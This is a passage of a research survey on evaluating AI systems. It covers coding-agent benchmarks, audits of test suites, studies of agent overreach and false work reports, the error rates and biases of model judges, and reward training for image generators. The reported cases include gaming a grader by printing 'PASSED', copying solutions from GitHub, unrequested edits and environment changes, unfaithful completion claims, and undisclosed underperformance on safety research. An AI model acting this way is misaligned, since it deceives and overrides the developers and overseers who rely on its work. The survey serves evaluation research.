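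The blind solution is a good check for missing requirements, but it covers only one reading of the instruction and can't detect tests that are too weak. The engineers discarded 33 tasks for insufficient tests and repaired one, so they dealt with false acceptance mainly by removing the tasks where they found it. V2's fuller instructions also make its tasks less like ordinary requests, so it measures whether an agent can carry out a detailed specification more than whether it can work out requirements the user left out.

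The researchers also changed the grading. Pro ran its tests in the same container (an isolated copy of the operating environment) that the agent had used, so a script that fixed nothing but replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED" got full marks. V2 applies the patch to a fresh container and blocks the internet while the agent works. Before the block, one model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it appeared to solve. Without access, it solved only 237 of them.

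Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the V2 tasks, so the benchmark can't distinguish between the strongest agents. A failure on it is now more informative than a success. Other leading systems solved each of the four tasks that Opus 5 failed, so every task is solvable by current agents.

### Tests that agents write

A team without a reference benchmark may ask a coding agent to write the tests. The usual check on such tests is that they fail on the old program and pass after a known fix. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, tried them on 82,579 other patches as well, across 619 tasks:

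| Agent | Fails before and passes after the reference fix | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | No errors on a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected more wrong patches than any other agent's, but they also rejected about half of the right ones. The standard in the last column is hard to meet, because an average task has about 45 right patches and 89 wrong ones, and the researchers had removed the easiest tasks. The benchmark's own tests decided which patches were right, so some disagreements may come from flaws in those tests. In a task from the web server Caddy, the issue didn't mention the order of some addresses or an error for an empty setting. Of these, the official test checked only the order, and one agent's test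 checked only the error.

### Auditing a set of tests

These studies suggest a procedure for a team that wants to check its own tests:

1. List everything the tests require, including names, values, messages, order and inputs. Next to each item, quote the words of the request that settle it, or name the existing convention that does. Mark the rest as open.
2. For each open item, try to describe a sensible program that follows the request and fails. If there is one, decide whether the detail matters. If it does, add it to the request, and if it doesn't, loosen the test.
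3. Run the tests on the unchanged program and on a known good fix. At least one test should fail on the first, and all should pass on the second. Check the log for tests that the software skipped, since a skipped test can look like a pass or a failure.
4. Make some wrong programs that look right. One might handle only the example in the request, another might miss an unusual input, and a third might leave out a function that depends on the change. If one passes, add a test for it, but only if the request rules out what it does.
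5. Collect several right programs that work in different ways. At least one should come from someone who has read only the request. If one fails, find the line in the test that rejected it and return to step 2.
6. After every change, rerun both collections. Report the share of wrong programs that pass and the share of right ones that fail as separate figures.
7. Grade each patch in a fresh copy of the environment, without the files or programs that the agent may have altered outside its patch.
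8. Have a person read a sample of passes as well as failures, with "unclear" as a permitted verdict. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, recommend recording where each test came from, whether the agent saw it, what it covers, who or what supplied the expected result, how it ran and how the reviewers settled disagreements. If the same model wrote both the program and the test, the record should state that too, since one misreading of the request could make them agree.

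## Finding overreach, broken rules and false reports that tests miss

Program tests check what the finished program does, so even sound ones rarely show whether the agent edited files it had no reason to touch, ignored a rule about how to work, or reported a result it never obtained. In real coding sessions, developers complain about broken rules and false reports more often than about faulty code.

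### What developers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. Most of the sessions came from chat histories that developers had published with their code. The rest came from an early release of SWE-chat, which Baumann and colleagues collect only from developers who opt in.

A language model, GPT-5.4, read each full session and listed the episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported each episode and kept 16,118 of the 29,896 episodes. In many of the rejected episodes, the model had criticised the agent for something the developer hadn't objected to. In others, it had assumed that the agent skipped a step that might only have been missing from the log. Two people then read 200 of the remaining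 episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

GPT-5.4 also labelled what went wrong, and its labels matched those of experts 84% of the time:

| What went wrong | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke a stated constraint | 38.33% | It turned a minimal database change into a full migration workflow |
| It misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | It added infinite scroll when the developer wanted pages |
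| It misreported its own work | 22.58% | It confirmed that a feature was complete, and the feature then failed in use |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.82% | It added a test with the wrong expected value |
| It misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | It blamed old settings for errors in the current code |
| It went beyond the request | 10.20% | Asked why a slide was in landscape format, it changed the format |
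| It ran a faulty command | 2.87% | It used syntax from a different command line |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some episodes have several labels. In about 90% of episodes, the only harm was extra effort or lost trust for the developer, and just 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those, the agent's changes to a login service destroyed user data.

These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents break rules. A developer who fixes a bug without complaining, or who believes a false report, produces no episode. Developers probably do this most often with small coding errors, which would make broken constraints look like a larger part of the problem than they are. Between February 2025 and April 2026, broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of episodes, but episodes became rarer per user message, so neither fault necessarily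 became more common.

SWE-chat links each session to the code that the developer finally saved, which gives some idea of how much correction happens outside the conversation. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived, and users deleted 29.8% without replacing it. Some of the deleted code may have been correct, since people also abandon experiments. In 41.1% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code, and some of those users may have read little of it. Finding faults that users don't mention requires inspecting the agent's work directly.

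### Changes outside the request

An unrequested change is easiest to recognise when the request is narrow. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on about 7,400 small jobs in real projects, such as completing one function, deleting one file or running one function and reporting the result. After each job, software compares the project with the original to list files that the agent created, changed or deleted without being asked. It also compares the structure of the code to find edits outside the target function. A language model reads the log for problems that file comparisons miss, such as newly installed packages and endless retries.

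The jobs that involve only running or testing a function show why a success rate isn't enough:

| Agent and model | Left unrequested files | Changed existing files | Changed the environment | Missed the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% | 8.5% | 28.0% | 0.5% |
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 41.0% | 10.5% | 2.5% | 11.5% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 21.0% | 13.0% | 16.5% | 31.5% |
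| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 30.0% | 53.0% | 50.0% |

Claude Code almost always reached the goal, but it left unrequested files behind in 79% of jobs. Most users would mind a leftover test script much less than a changed environment, so the separate columns are more useful than their average. The last column is the least reliable, because the language model agreed with people on only 72.0% of verdicts about whether the agent had reached its goal, compared with 92.5% of verdicts about the environment.

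Do and colleagues report file-reading faults in up to 98.5% of jobs on the benchmark, but this figure is hard to interpret because it counts both agents that skip a necessary file and agents that read more files than necessary. Skipping a file can lead to a wrong edit, while reading an extra one may just be careful work.

The researchers tried adding written rules to the prompt, but this barely changed the average fault rate, which went from 12.8% to 13.0% for smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% for OpenHands. Giving each agent a few rules and narrow tools chosen for the job, such as one that can edit only a single function, lowered the rates to 6.1% and 12.3%. OpenHands improved less, partly because it could still change files through its general editor and the command line. Some overreach therefore depends on what the tools permit as well as on how the model interprets the request.

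These models date from 2025, and newer ones can behave very differently. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

### Rules about how to work

The finished files don't always show whether an agent followed the rules. If a project requires the agent to ask before it saves a change to the shared history, only a record of the run can show whether it asked. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded every model call and tool use in the 217 coding tasks in *OCTOBENCH*.

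The rules in these tasks come from system prompts, project files, tool and skill descriptions, saved notes and the user's messages. GPT-5.1 wrote yes-or-no checks based on the instructions and 16 trial runs of each task, and people reviewed the checks. This produced 7,098 checks, about 33 per task. Three language models then judged each run, skipping any rule that applied only under a condition that never arose.

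Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the eight models tested, passed 85.64% of the checks but passed every check in only 28.11% of tasks. Doubao-Seed-1.8, the lowest, passed 79.75% of the checks and every check in 9.66% of tasks. These results show a gap between following most of the rules and following all of them. Ding and colleagues describe it as a gap between solving a task and following its rules, but both figures measure compliance.

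If failures were independent, a model that passed 85.64% of checks would pass all 33 in fewer than 1% of tasks. The actual figure is 28.11%, so failures cluster, with some runs breaking many rules and others none. A developer who reads a few clean runs could therefore overrate the model.

OctoBench also gives credit for rules that an agent would have followed anyway, while Harness-IF identifies such rules by withholding them from the agent. In a subset of tasks, the researchers gave models a list of the rules they had broken and had them try again. Full compliance rose from 38.4% to 45.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 21.4% to 38.2% for ChatGLM-4.6, so most second attempts still broke at least one rule.

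### Claims in the final report

Many developers decide whether to accept an agent's work by reading its closing message. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) call a claim unfaithful if it is false or goes beyond what the agent's records support. They began with 339 claims from SWE-chat that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent overstated what its work achieved. The others misreported a result, credited evidence to the wrong thing or gave a faulty technical explanation.

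Many of these claims accompanied real work. In one session, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". The change reached the right copy only after the user questioned the report. In another, the agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had run on the previous version. A reviewer who only confirmed that the tests had passed, or that a health check existed, would have accepted these reports.

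Those cases still depended on a user noticing. To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions with the records of the work before them. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37.24%). The reports they used to test a detector contained nearly six checkable claims each, and the detector's published error rates imply that about a fifth of those claims were unfaithful. The true figures could be higher, because the researchers left a claim unresolved when the records were insufficient to judge it.

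FaithDetector is GPT-6 Astra with instructions based on the faults found in the first set of claims. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7%, and 78.8% of its alarms were correct. The instructions helped it detect, for example, that a list described as having "infinite scroll" had a "Load more" button. But the researchers' labels may share some of the detector's mistakes, so these figures may overstate its accuracy.

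A claim can fit the agent's records and still be wrong about the program. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, tested this by comparing final reports with the results of hidden tests. Their 69 tasks each consist of 5 to 15 large requests, and the agent builds each step on its own earlier code. A language model labelled 2,157 of the final reports from nine models:

| Final report | Share of failed steps |
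|---|---|
| Says the step is complete and names no gap | 52% |
| Names a failing check or missing feature | 26% |
| Gives lack of time as the reason for stopping | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

Agents also reported 73% of the successful steps as complete with no gaps. Overall, 65% of steps failed. Out of 100 steps, agents would therefore report about 34 of the 65 failures and about 26 of the 35 successes as complete. Of those 60 reports, 34 would be wrong, so a step reported as complete still has an estimated 57% chance of having failed, compared with 65% for all steps.

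A model's claim that it has completed a step is more informative for some models than for others. Steps that Claude Opus 5.5 declared complete failed 26% of the time, compared with 43% for all its steps. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 82% and 86%, so its claims were almost no help in predicting whether a step had succeeded.

These errors don't show that the agents misrepresented what they found. A step fails if the program misses any requirement, and agents often relied on tests that were too narrow. Claude Fable 5.1 once wrote a page-layout program that passed every public test but sized some elements wrongly. Only two public tests covered those elements, compared with 22 hidden tests. The agent's records showed that the program had passed the public tests, but not that it was finished.

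A scorer that only penalises false claims would reward a report that makes no claims. Yang and colleagues suggest testing a scorer on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. A good scorer should rate the accurate report highest.

Poor work can also go unreported for reasons other than misunderstanding. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing this.

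### What a maintainer would accept

A change can do what was asked and still be unwelcome to a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark of 150 tasks that maintainers wrote for their own projects. It combines several checks:

- Hidden tests check the program's behaviour. If a valid solution uses different names or messages, a language model can adapt the tests to it.
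- A scope check limits which files the agent may change and how many lines. A language model can also check that an edit stays within a particular function.
- The agent's own tests must fail on the original program.
- A language model compares the code with the maintainer's standards for style and design.

The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, meaning that failing any of them would rule out accepting the change:

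score = 0 if the change fails a blocker; otherwise, the weighted share of all criteria met

If 60 of 100 changes clear every blocker and those 60 meet 80% of the weighted criteria on average, the score is 48%, although a maintainer could accept 60% of the changes.

The check on the agent's tests can accept inadequate tests. If the task is to add a new function, any test that calls it will fail on the original program, even if the test never examines the result. The hidden tests are still needed to check that the function works.

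Style criteria can cause false rejections too. One task was to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same text either way, but the change failed a blocker because a later edit to the function would affect only the first line. The objection is reasonable, but the request didn't say how to handle long warnings. FrontierCode deliberately leaves such details for the agent to infer, so it measures both how well an agent follows the written request and how well it anticipates what a maintainer wants.

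In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%. Anthropic (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0. Scores on different versions of a benchmark aren't directly comparable, so the difference doesn't measure progress.

### Reviewing one run

A reviewer with little time should start with commands that affect anything outside the project. Of the 11 episodes of lasting damage that Tang and colleagues found, five involved external systems. A full review covers four things:

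1. **Difference in files.** Compare the project with a copy from before the run, including files that version control ignores. Match every addition, edit and deletion to part of the request, and ask about or undo anything left over.
2. **Commands run.** Look for installed packages, changed settings, uploads, deployments and deletions elsewhere, since a file comparison may miss them. Check what the agent did after each command that failed.
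3. **Rules in force.** Collect them from the system prompt, project files, tool descriptions and all of the user's messages, including later corrections. Mark each rule as followed, broken or not triggered, and note the step that settles it. For a prohibition, check the whole run.
4. **Claims made.** Find the record behind each claim in the final report, and check that it concerns the right file, version and conditions. "All tests pass" needs the full output of a test run made after the last edit. Then look for failed checks and unfinished requirements that the report leaves out.

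## Checking the scorer before trusting the score

A benchmark score depends on how well the system follows instructions and on how often the scorer is wrong. Developers can separate the two by having people judge some of the results:

1. Draw a random sample of results from each system. Have people label each one good or bad without seeing the scorer's verdict or which system produced it.
2. Count the share of good results that the scorer passes and the share of bad results that it passes.
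3. Use those two shares to correct the headline figure.
4. Repeat the check when the systems, the instructions or the scorer change.

### Correcting the headline figure

Suppose a scorer passes 95% of good results and 20% of bad ones, and reports a success rate of 60%. That figure includes correct passes and false acceptances:

reported rate = true rate × share of good results passed + (1 − true rate) × share of bad results passed

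Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate − share of bad results passed) / (share of good results passed − share of bad results passed)

The corrected estimate here is 0.40 / 0.75, or about 53%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

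The same scorer can overrate one system and underrate another. This one overstates true rates below 80% and understates those above it, so a perfect system would score only 95%. It also shrinks differences between systems, so a true lead of 10 points appears as 7.5.

The correction adds uncertainty because the two shares are estimates. If they come from 100 good and 100 bad results, and the scorer has judged 1,000 results in all, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of about 46% to 60%. Ignoring the scorer's errors would give 57% to 63%, which is narrower but excludes the corrected estimate. Scoring an unlimited number of results would narrow the corrected interval only to about 47% to 59%, so labeling more results by hand is a better use of extra effort.

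People could also label 200 random results and report the share of good ones, which would give about the same interval without a scorer. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven model judges was accurate enough to beat this simpler method. A scorer saves more work if developers can reuse its error rates for the next system, but those rates may change from one system to the next.

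### The GenEval audit

In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues published an audit of GenEval's scores for eight image generators, six of which they also tested with rewritten prompts. Three people judged each picture, giving 23,226 annotations in total, and the majority judgment was used. The annotators answered separate questions about whether the picture matched the prompt and whether it was well made, which helped them avoid failing a picture because it was ugly.

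| Generator | People | GenEval | Gap | People, rewritten prompts | GenEval, rewritten prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5% | 44.8% | −2.4 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6% | 53.5% | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2% | 69.8% | 5.4 | 85.9% | 79.2% | 6.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0% | 69.6% | 7.4 | 92.8% | 82.5% | 10.3 |
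| Flux.1-dev | 73.1% | 62.9% | 10.1 | 95.3% | 79.6% | 15.7 |
| Bagel | 87.7% | 78.8% | 8.9 | 95.1% | 86.1% | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4% | 81.4% | 11.0 | 94.8% | 87.2% | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1% | 75.4% | 17.7 | 96.7% | 82.1% | 14.6 |

The error was at most about 3 points for the first two generators, which came out before GenEval, and grew to 17.7 points for Gemini. Kamath and colleagues attribute this growth to a change in the generated images. GenEval's object detector was trained on COCO, a collection of photographs from 2014 in which dining tables are usually seen from above, with chairs or people around them. The detector recognised a dining table drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled one drawn by Bagel as a bench.

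The gap could grow even if the detector's error rates stayed the same. On the original prompts, a scorer that passed 87% of correct pictures and 14% of wrong ones from every generator would come within 2 points of GenEval's reported score for six of the eight generators. Its false acceptances would offset its false rejections for weak generators, but strong generators produce few wrong pictures for it to accept. It would still have given Gemini about 82%, so fixed error rates explain only about 11 points of Gemini's 17.7-point gap. GenEval must have rejected at least 19% of Gemini's correct pictures.

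The evidence of drift is clearer for newer scorers. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three vision-language models released between August 2024 and September 2025. With each model, VQAScore separated correct from incorrect pictures well for generators released before that model, and less well for later ones. They measured this with AUROC, which doesn't depend on how many of the pictures are correct. Soft-TIFA's accuracy fell less, but they warn that it may drift too.

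The errors also changed the ranking. With the original prompts, GenEval ranked Gemini third, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people ranked it first. With rewritten prompts, GenEval ranked Gemini just below Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Rewriting the prompts raised the human scores of all six generators, but increased GenEval's error for four and reduced it for Qwen-Image and Gemini. Adding the same number of points to every score therefore wouldn't correct them.

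The drift also hid that the benchmark was nearly solved. With rewritten prompts, human raters scored the four best generators between 94.8% and 96.7%. GenEval scored the same four between 79.6% and 87.2%, which seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement. Flux.1-dev, the oldest of the four, came out in August 2024, so the benchmark had been nearly solved for over a year. During that time, many papers reported gains of 2 or 3 points, well within the scorer's error.

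### Error rates that don't carry over

Even on the same prompts, a scorer can make different errors for two systems. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared two ways to get better pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In the first, the original generator made 16 pictures and a vision-language model picked one. In the second, a version trained with GenEval's score as its reward made a single picture. People and two automatic scorers then judged one picture of each kind for 398 prompts:

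| | Picked from 16 | Trained version |
|---|---|---|
| **People:** pictures passed | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| **Detector:** pictures passed | 59.5% | 70.4% |
| Correct pictures passed | 78.9% | 89.7% |
| Wrong pictures passed | 13.6% | 9.4% |
| **Vision-language model:** pictures passed | 77.1% | 76.6% |
| Correct pictures passed | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Wrong pictures passed | 34.7% | 18.8% |

People rated the trained version 5.5 points higher. The lead was twice as large when the detector scored the pictures, and it disappeared when the vision-language model did. The detector overstated the lead because it follows GenEval's rules, which the trained version had learned to satisfy. The vision-language model missed the lead because another vision-language model had chosen each picked picture from 16 candidates, so the errors that remained tended to be ones such models overlook.

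Correcting the vision-language model's score for the picked pictures with error rates from the trained version gives 76.5% instead of 70.4%, which hides the trained version's lead.

Correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can be worse than not correcting them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. The formula divides by the difference between the share of correct answers the judge passes and the share of wrong answers it passes, so a small difference magnifies any remaining error. That difference was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma 3's.

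Fiedler got better results from PPI++, which requires hand labels for each system. It takes the share of results that people passed in the labelled sample and adjusts that share according to how the scorer's pass rate on the sample differs from its pass rate on all the results. This put the right model ahead, but with an estimated lead of about 15 points instead of 4.8. When a scorer can barely tell good results from bad ones, relying on the hand labels alone is safer.

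### When scorers and people disagree

Two scorers can also disagree because they measure different things. In *JoLT*, which presents a method for making large, densely detailed pictures, Koroglu, Jeanneret and colleagues (2026) scored 1,600 pictures with nine metrics of how well a picture matches its prompt. The rank correlation between pairs of metrics averaged only 0.245. It was 0.88 between two versions of Davidsonian Scene Graph and 0.61 between two versions of CLIPScore, but never above 0.48 between metrics from different families.

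The choice of metric changed the conclusion. Six metrics ranked JoLT last of four methods, while a seventh, LMM4LMM, scored it almost as high as the best. People thought JoLT matched the prompt better than two of its rivals and about as well as the third. Koroglu and colleagues suggest that JoLT's added detail crowds out the requested elements, so metrics that check those elements one by one fail it. This can't be the whole explanation, because VQAScore uses a single question about the whole prompt and also ranked JoLT last. The pictures are unusually crowded, so metrics may agree more on ordinary ones.

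Scorers can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Blending Concepts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two models to judge 11 image generators on visual metaphors. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.991, but each model reached only about 80% balanced accuracy against people's answers on a sample of 200 pictures. Errors on individual pictures can average out in a ranking, and two models can also make the same mistakes.

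People disagree with each other too. In *AVENUE* (2026), a benchmark for video editing, people agreed with each other on 71.1% of pairs, and a model judge agreed with them nearly as often, on 67.0%. People agree more when prompts are simple. In the GenEval audit, all three annotators gave the same verdict on 85.1% of the pictures.

Written rules can settle some disagreements. When a second person checked 55 of Bhatnagar's prompts, five verdicts differed, all over how to interpret a colour or a count. So it is worth having two people label part of the sample, discuss their differences and write down what they decide before labelling the rest. The correction formula treats the human labels as correct, so it can't remove mistakes in them.

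### Bias in model judges

A model judge may prefer its own output. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), five language models wrote code for diagrams that explain school problems, and two of them judged the results for 20 problems. GPT-5 gave its own explanations 81.8% and ranked itself first, while Gemini 3.0 Pro gave them 61.2% and ranked GPT-5 last. Part of that 20.6-point gap comes from GPT-5 being more lenient in general, since it also scored Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations 9.4 points higher than Gemini did. Without human labels for the same explanations, it's unclear how much of the rest is GPT-5 overrating itself and how much is Gemini underrating it.

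Tests on text show the same tendency with more judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports a similar bias in models that judge image captions.

The evidence that judges favor their own company's models is weaker for images. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) found that GPT-4o scored edits by OpenAI's image model about the same as other judges did, and that Gemini scored edits by Google's model more strictly than the other judges did. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked image generators in the same order. One possible reason is that a company's judge and its image generator are often separate models, so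 the judge has less in common with the output.

The order in which a judge sees the options can change which one it picks. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) asked vision-language models to pick the best of several pictures. A 4-billion-parameter model picked the first one 49% of the time, when chance would give 28%, and reordering the pictures changed its choice for 60% of prompts. An 8-billion-parameter model showed almost no such bias. Keeping only the choices that survived reordering helped the smaller model but mostly discarded good choices by the larger one.

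*MEDit-Bench* (2026) found that when a judge compared two videos, whichever came first had an advantage of 17.7 percentage points. Repeated runs in the same order still agreed 83% to 87% of the time, so a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of this advantage.

Judges of code have similar problems. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that these judges can match people's preferences on average, but that their verdicts depend on the model, the task format and the wording of the prompt. A developer can test the effect of wording by rephrasing the judge's prompt and counting how many verdicts change.

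### How many trials are enough

Even a perfect scorer leaves uncertainty when there are few trials. If a robot succeeds in 40 of 50 trials, its measured success rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%. This comes from the Wilson formula, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for its robot results:

interval = (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

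Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of trials and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 50, the interval is 0.779 ± 0.109, or between 67% and 89%. With 8 successes in 10 trials, it widens to between 49% and 94%. For results on individual tasks, *RoboLab* (2026) therefore recommends at least 100 runs per task.

Comparing two robots takes more trials than measuring one. According to *Physical AI* (2026), detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% with 80% probability takes about 356 trials of each model, nearly twice the 180 in RoboDojo. This assumes the trials are independent, so 356 may not be enough if many share an operator or a physical setup.

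Sequential tests can reduce the number of trials by letting testers stop once the evidence is strong enough, with rules that account for repeated checks. *Physical AI* cites one that needs up to 32% fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to partial scores, which can provide more information per trial than success or failure alone. Testers can also pair real trials with simulated ones and use the differences to correct the simulator's score. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that this saves up to a quarter of the real trials when real and simulated results are strongly correlated, and none when they are unrelated.

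The Wilson interval doesn't allow for errors by the scorer. Suppose a video judge with the error rates from the first example, 95% and 20%, passed 40 of the 50 runs. The corrected success rate is still 80%, because this scorer's two kinds of error cancel out at that rate. But the interval widens to about 63% to 92%, and it would be wider still if the error rates came from a small labelled sample.

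## Training image generators to follow prompts

An image generator trained on a score can learn to produce pictures that the scorer overrates. Developers therefore have to choose the feedback carefully and watch for damage that it doesn't measure.

### Kinds of feedback

Human preference models predict which of two pictures people would choose. Older examples, such as PickScore, HPS and ImageReward, are built on CLIP or similar networks. Newer ones use vision-language models. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes these as more accurate but says that querying them throughout training takes a lot of compute. A preference model combines faithfulness to the prompt and beauty in one number, and *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows a picture that received a high score from one such model, HPSv3, while breaking the prompt's constraints.

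Object detectors and text readers check narrower requirements. A typical reward for counting is:

reward = 1 − |number found − number requested| / number requested

If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the image shows three, the reward is 0.75. For lettering, the reward is 1 minus the number of wrong characters divided by the length of the requested text, with a minimum of 0. These rewards ignore the rest of the picture. Question-answering scores can cover almost any prompt, but a vision-language model has to answer every question about every training image.

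### Three ways to train on a score

| Method | How the generator learns | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Following the scorer's gradient | Software calculates how small changes to the picture would raise the score, and adjusts the generator to make them | Many scorers, including object counts, provide no usable gradient |
| Preferred and rejected pairs | Training favours the better picture of each pair over the worse one | A pair doesn't record how much better one picture is |
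| Reinforcement learning | The generator makes new pictures and training favours those with high rewards | Making the pictures takes most of the computing time |

Gradient methods are sensitive to their settings. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that a penalty setting of 10 worked well for one generator but broke a smaller one, which did best at 0.1. Testing each setting took 32 hours on an H100 GPU.

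Training on pairs can also be unstable. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the generator FLUX.1-dev on pictures made in advance. When they used pairs, the generator's pictures began to collapse when its GenEval score had risen only from 0.62 to 0.65. Training on groups of six pictures with their actual rewards raised the score to 0.85.

### Flow-GRPO step by step

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought group comparison to the kind of generator that most current image systems use. Training repeats five steps:

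1. Generate a group of pictures, typically 24, for one prompt. Use 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40, which makes training about four times faster.
2. Add a little fresh randomness at every denoising step.
3. Score the finished pictures and calculate each one's group-relative advantage.
4. Make the denoising steps behind the better pictures more likely and those behind the worse pictures less likely, with a cap on each update.
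5. Penalise the generator for moving away from its original behaviour.

Different starting noise already produces different pictures, so a scorer could rank them without the randomness in step 2. But the update in step 4 requires probabilities, and calculating them takes a lot of computation in a deterministic generator, where each partly finished picture has only one possible successor. Adding noise makes each generation step a random draw around the network's prediction, and the probability of that draw has a simple formula. The noise also lets the generator try more variations.

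The noisy step is:

next *x* = *x* + [*v* + (σ²/2*t*) × (*x* + (1 − *t*)*v*)] × Δ*t* + σ × √|Δ*t*| × ε

Here *x* is the partly finished picture, *v* is the direction the network predicts, *t* runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished), Δ*t* is the step in *t*, and ε is the fresh noise. The term with σ² compensates for the fresh noise, so that the pictures at every stage have the same distribution as they would without it.

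For example, suppose the network predicts 0.50 for a single number in the picture, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the sampled value is 0.60. If the picture receives a high reward, training might move the prediction to 0.52. The probability density at 0.60 then rises by a factor of exp(0.5 − 0.32), or about 1.2.

Liu and colleagues set the noise level σ to *a* × √(*t*/(1 − *t*)) and tried several values of *a*. Learning was slow at 0.1 and fastest from about 0.7. Much larger values ruined the pictures, so every reward was zero and training failed.

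According to *CANDOR* (2026), the released code divides by the standard deviation across the whole batch of prompts instead of within one group. This reduces the risk of magnifying tiny differences between scores.

### What the training adds

Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) examined how much of that gain a user could get by generating several pictures with the original model and keeping the best. For five of the six skills, picking from eight pictures with the same detector recovered 90% of the gain, so training had mostly made the generator produce its good pictures more reliably.

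On spatial relations, by contrast, training improved results in a way that picking the best of the original model's attempts could not. The original model succeeded in 16% of its pictures. If every prompt had that chance, 32 attempts would almost always include a success, but 31 of the 100 prompts never produced one. The trained model succeeded on those 31 prompts 93% of the time.

That gain came late in training. In a smaller run on relations alone, the first 26,000 training images helped about as much as allowing one extra attempt per prompt. After 78,000, the generator could follow many prompts that the original had failed on, especially when training had included both objects. An early rise in reward is therefore weak evidence that a generator has learned a new skill.

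The detector that supplied the reward also counted all these successes. It rejected every "purple bear" that the original model drew as a toy, because it classified them as teddy bears. Training also reduced the variety among pictures for the same prompt by a third.

### Faster methods since Flow-GRPO

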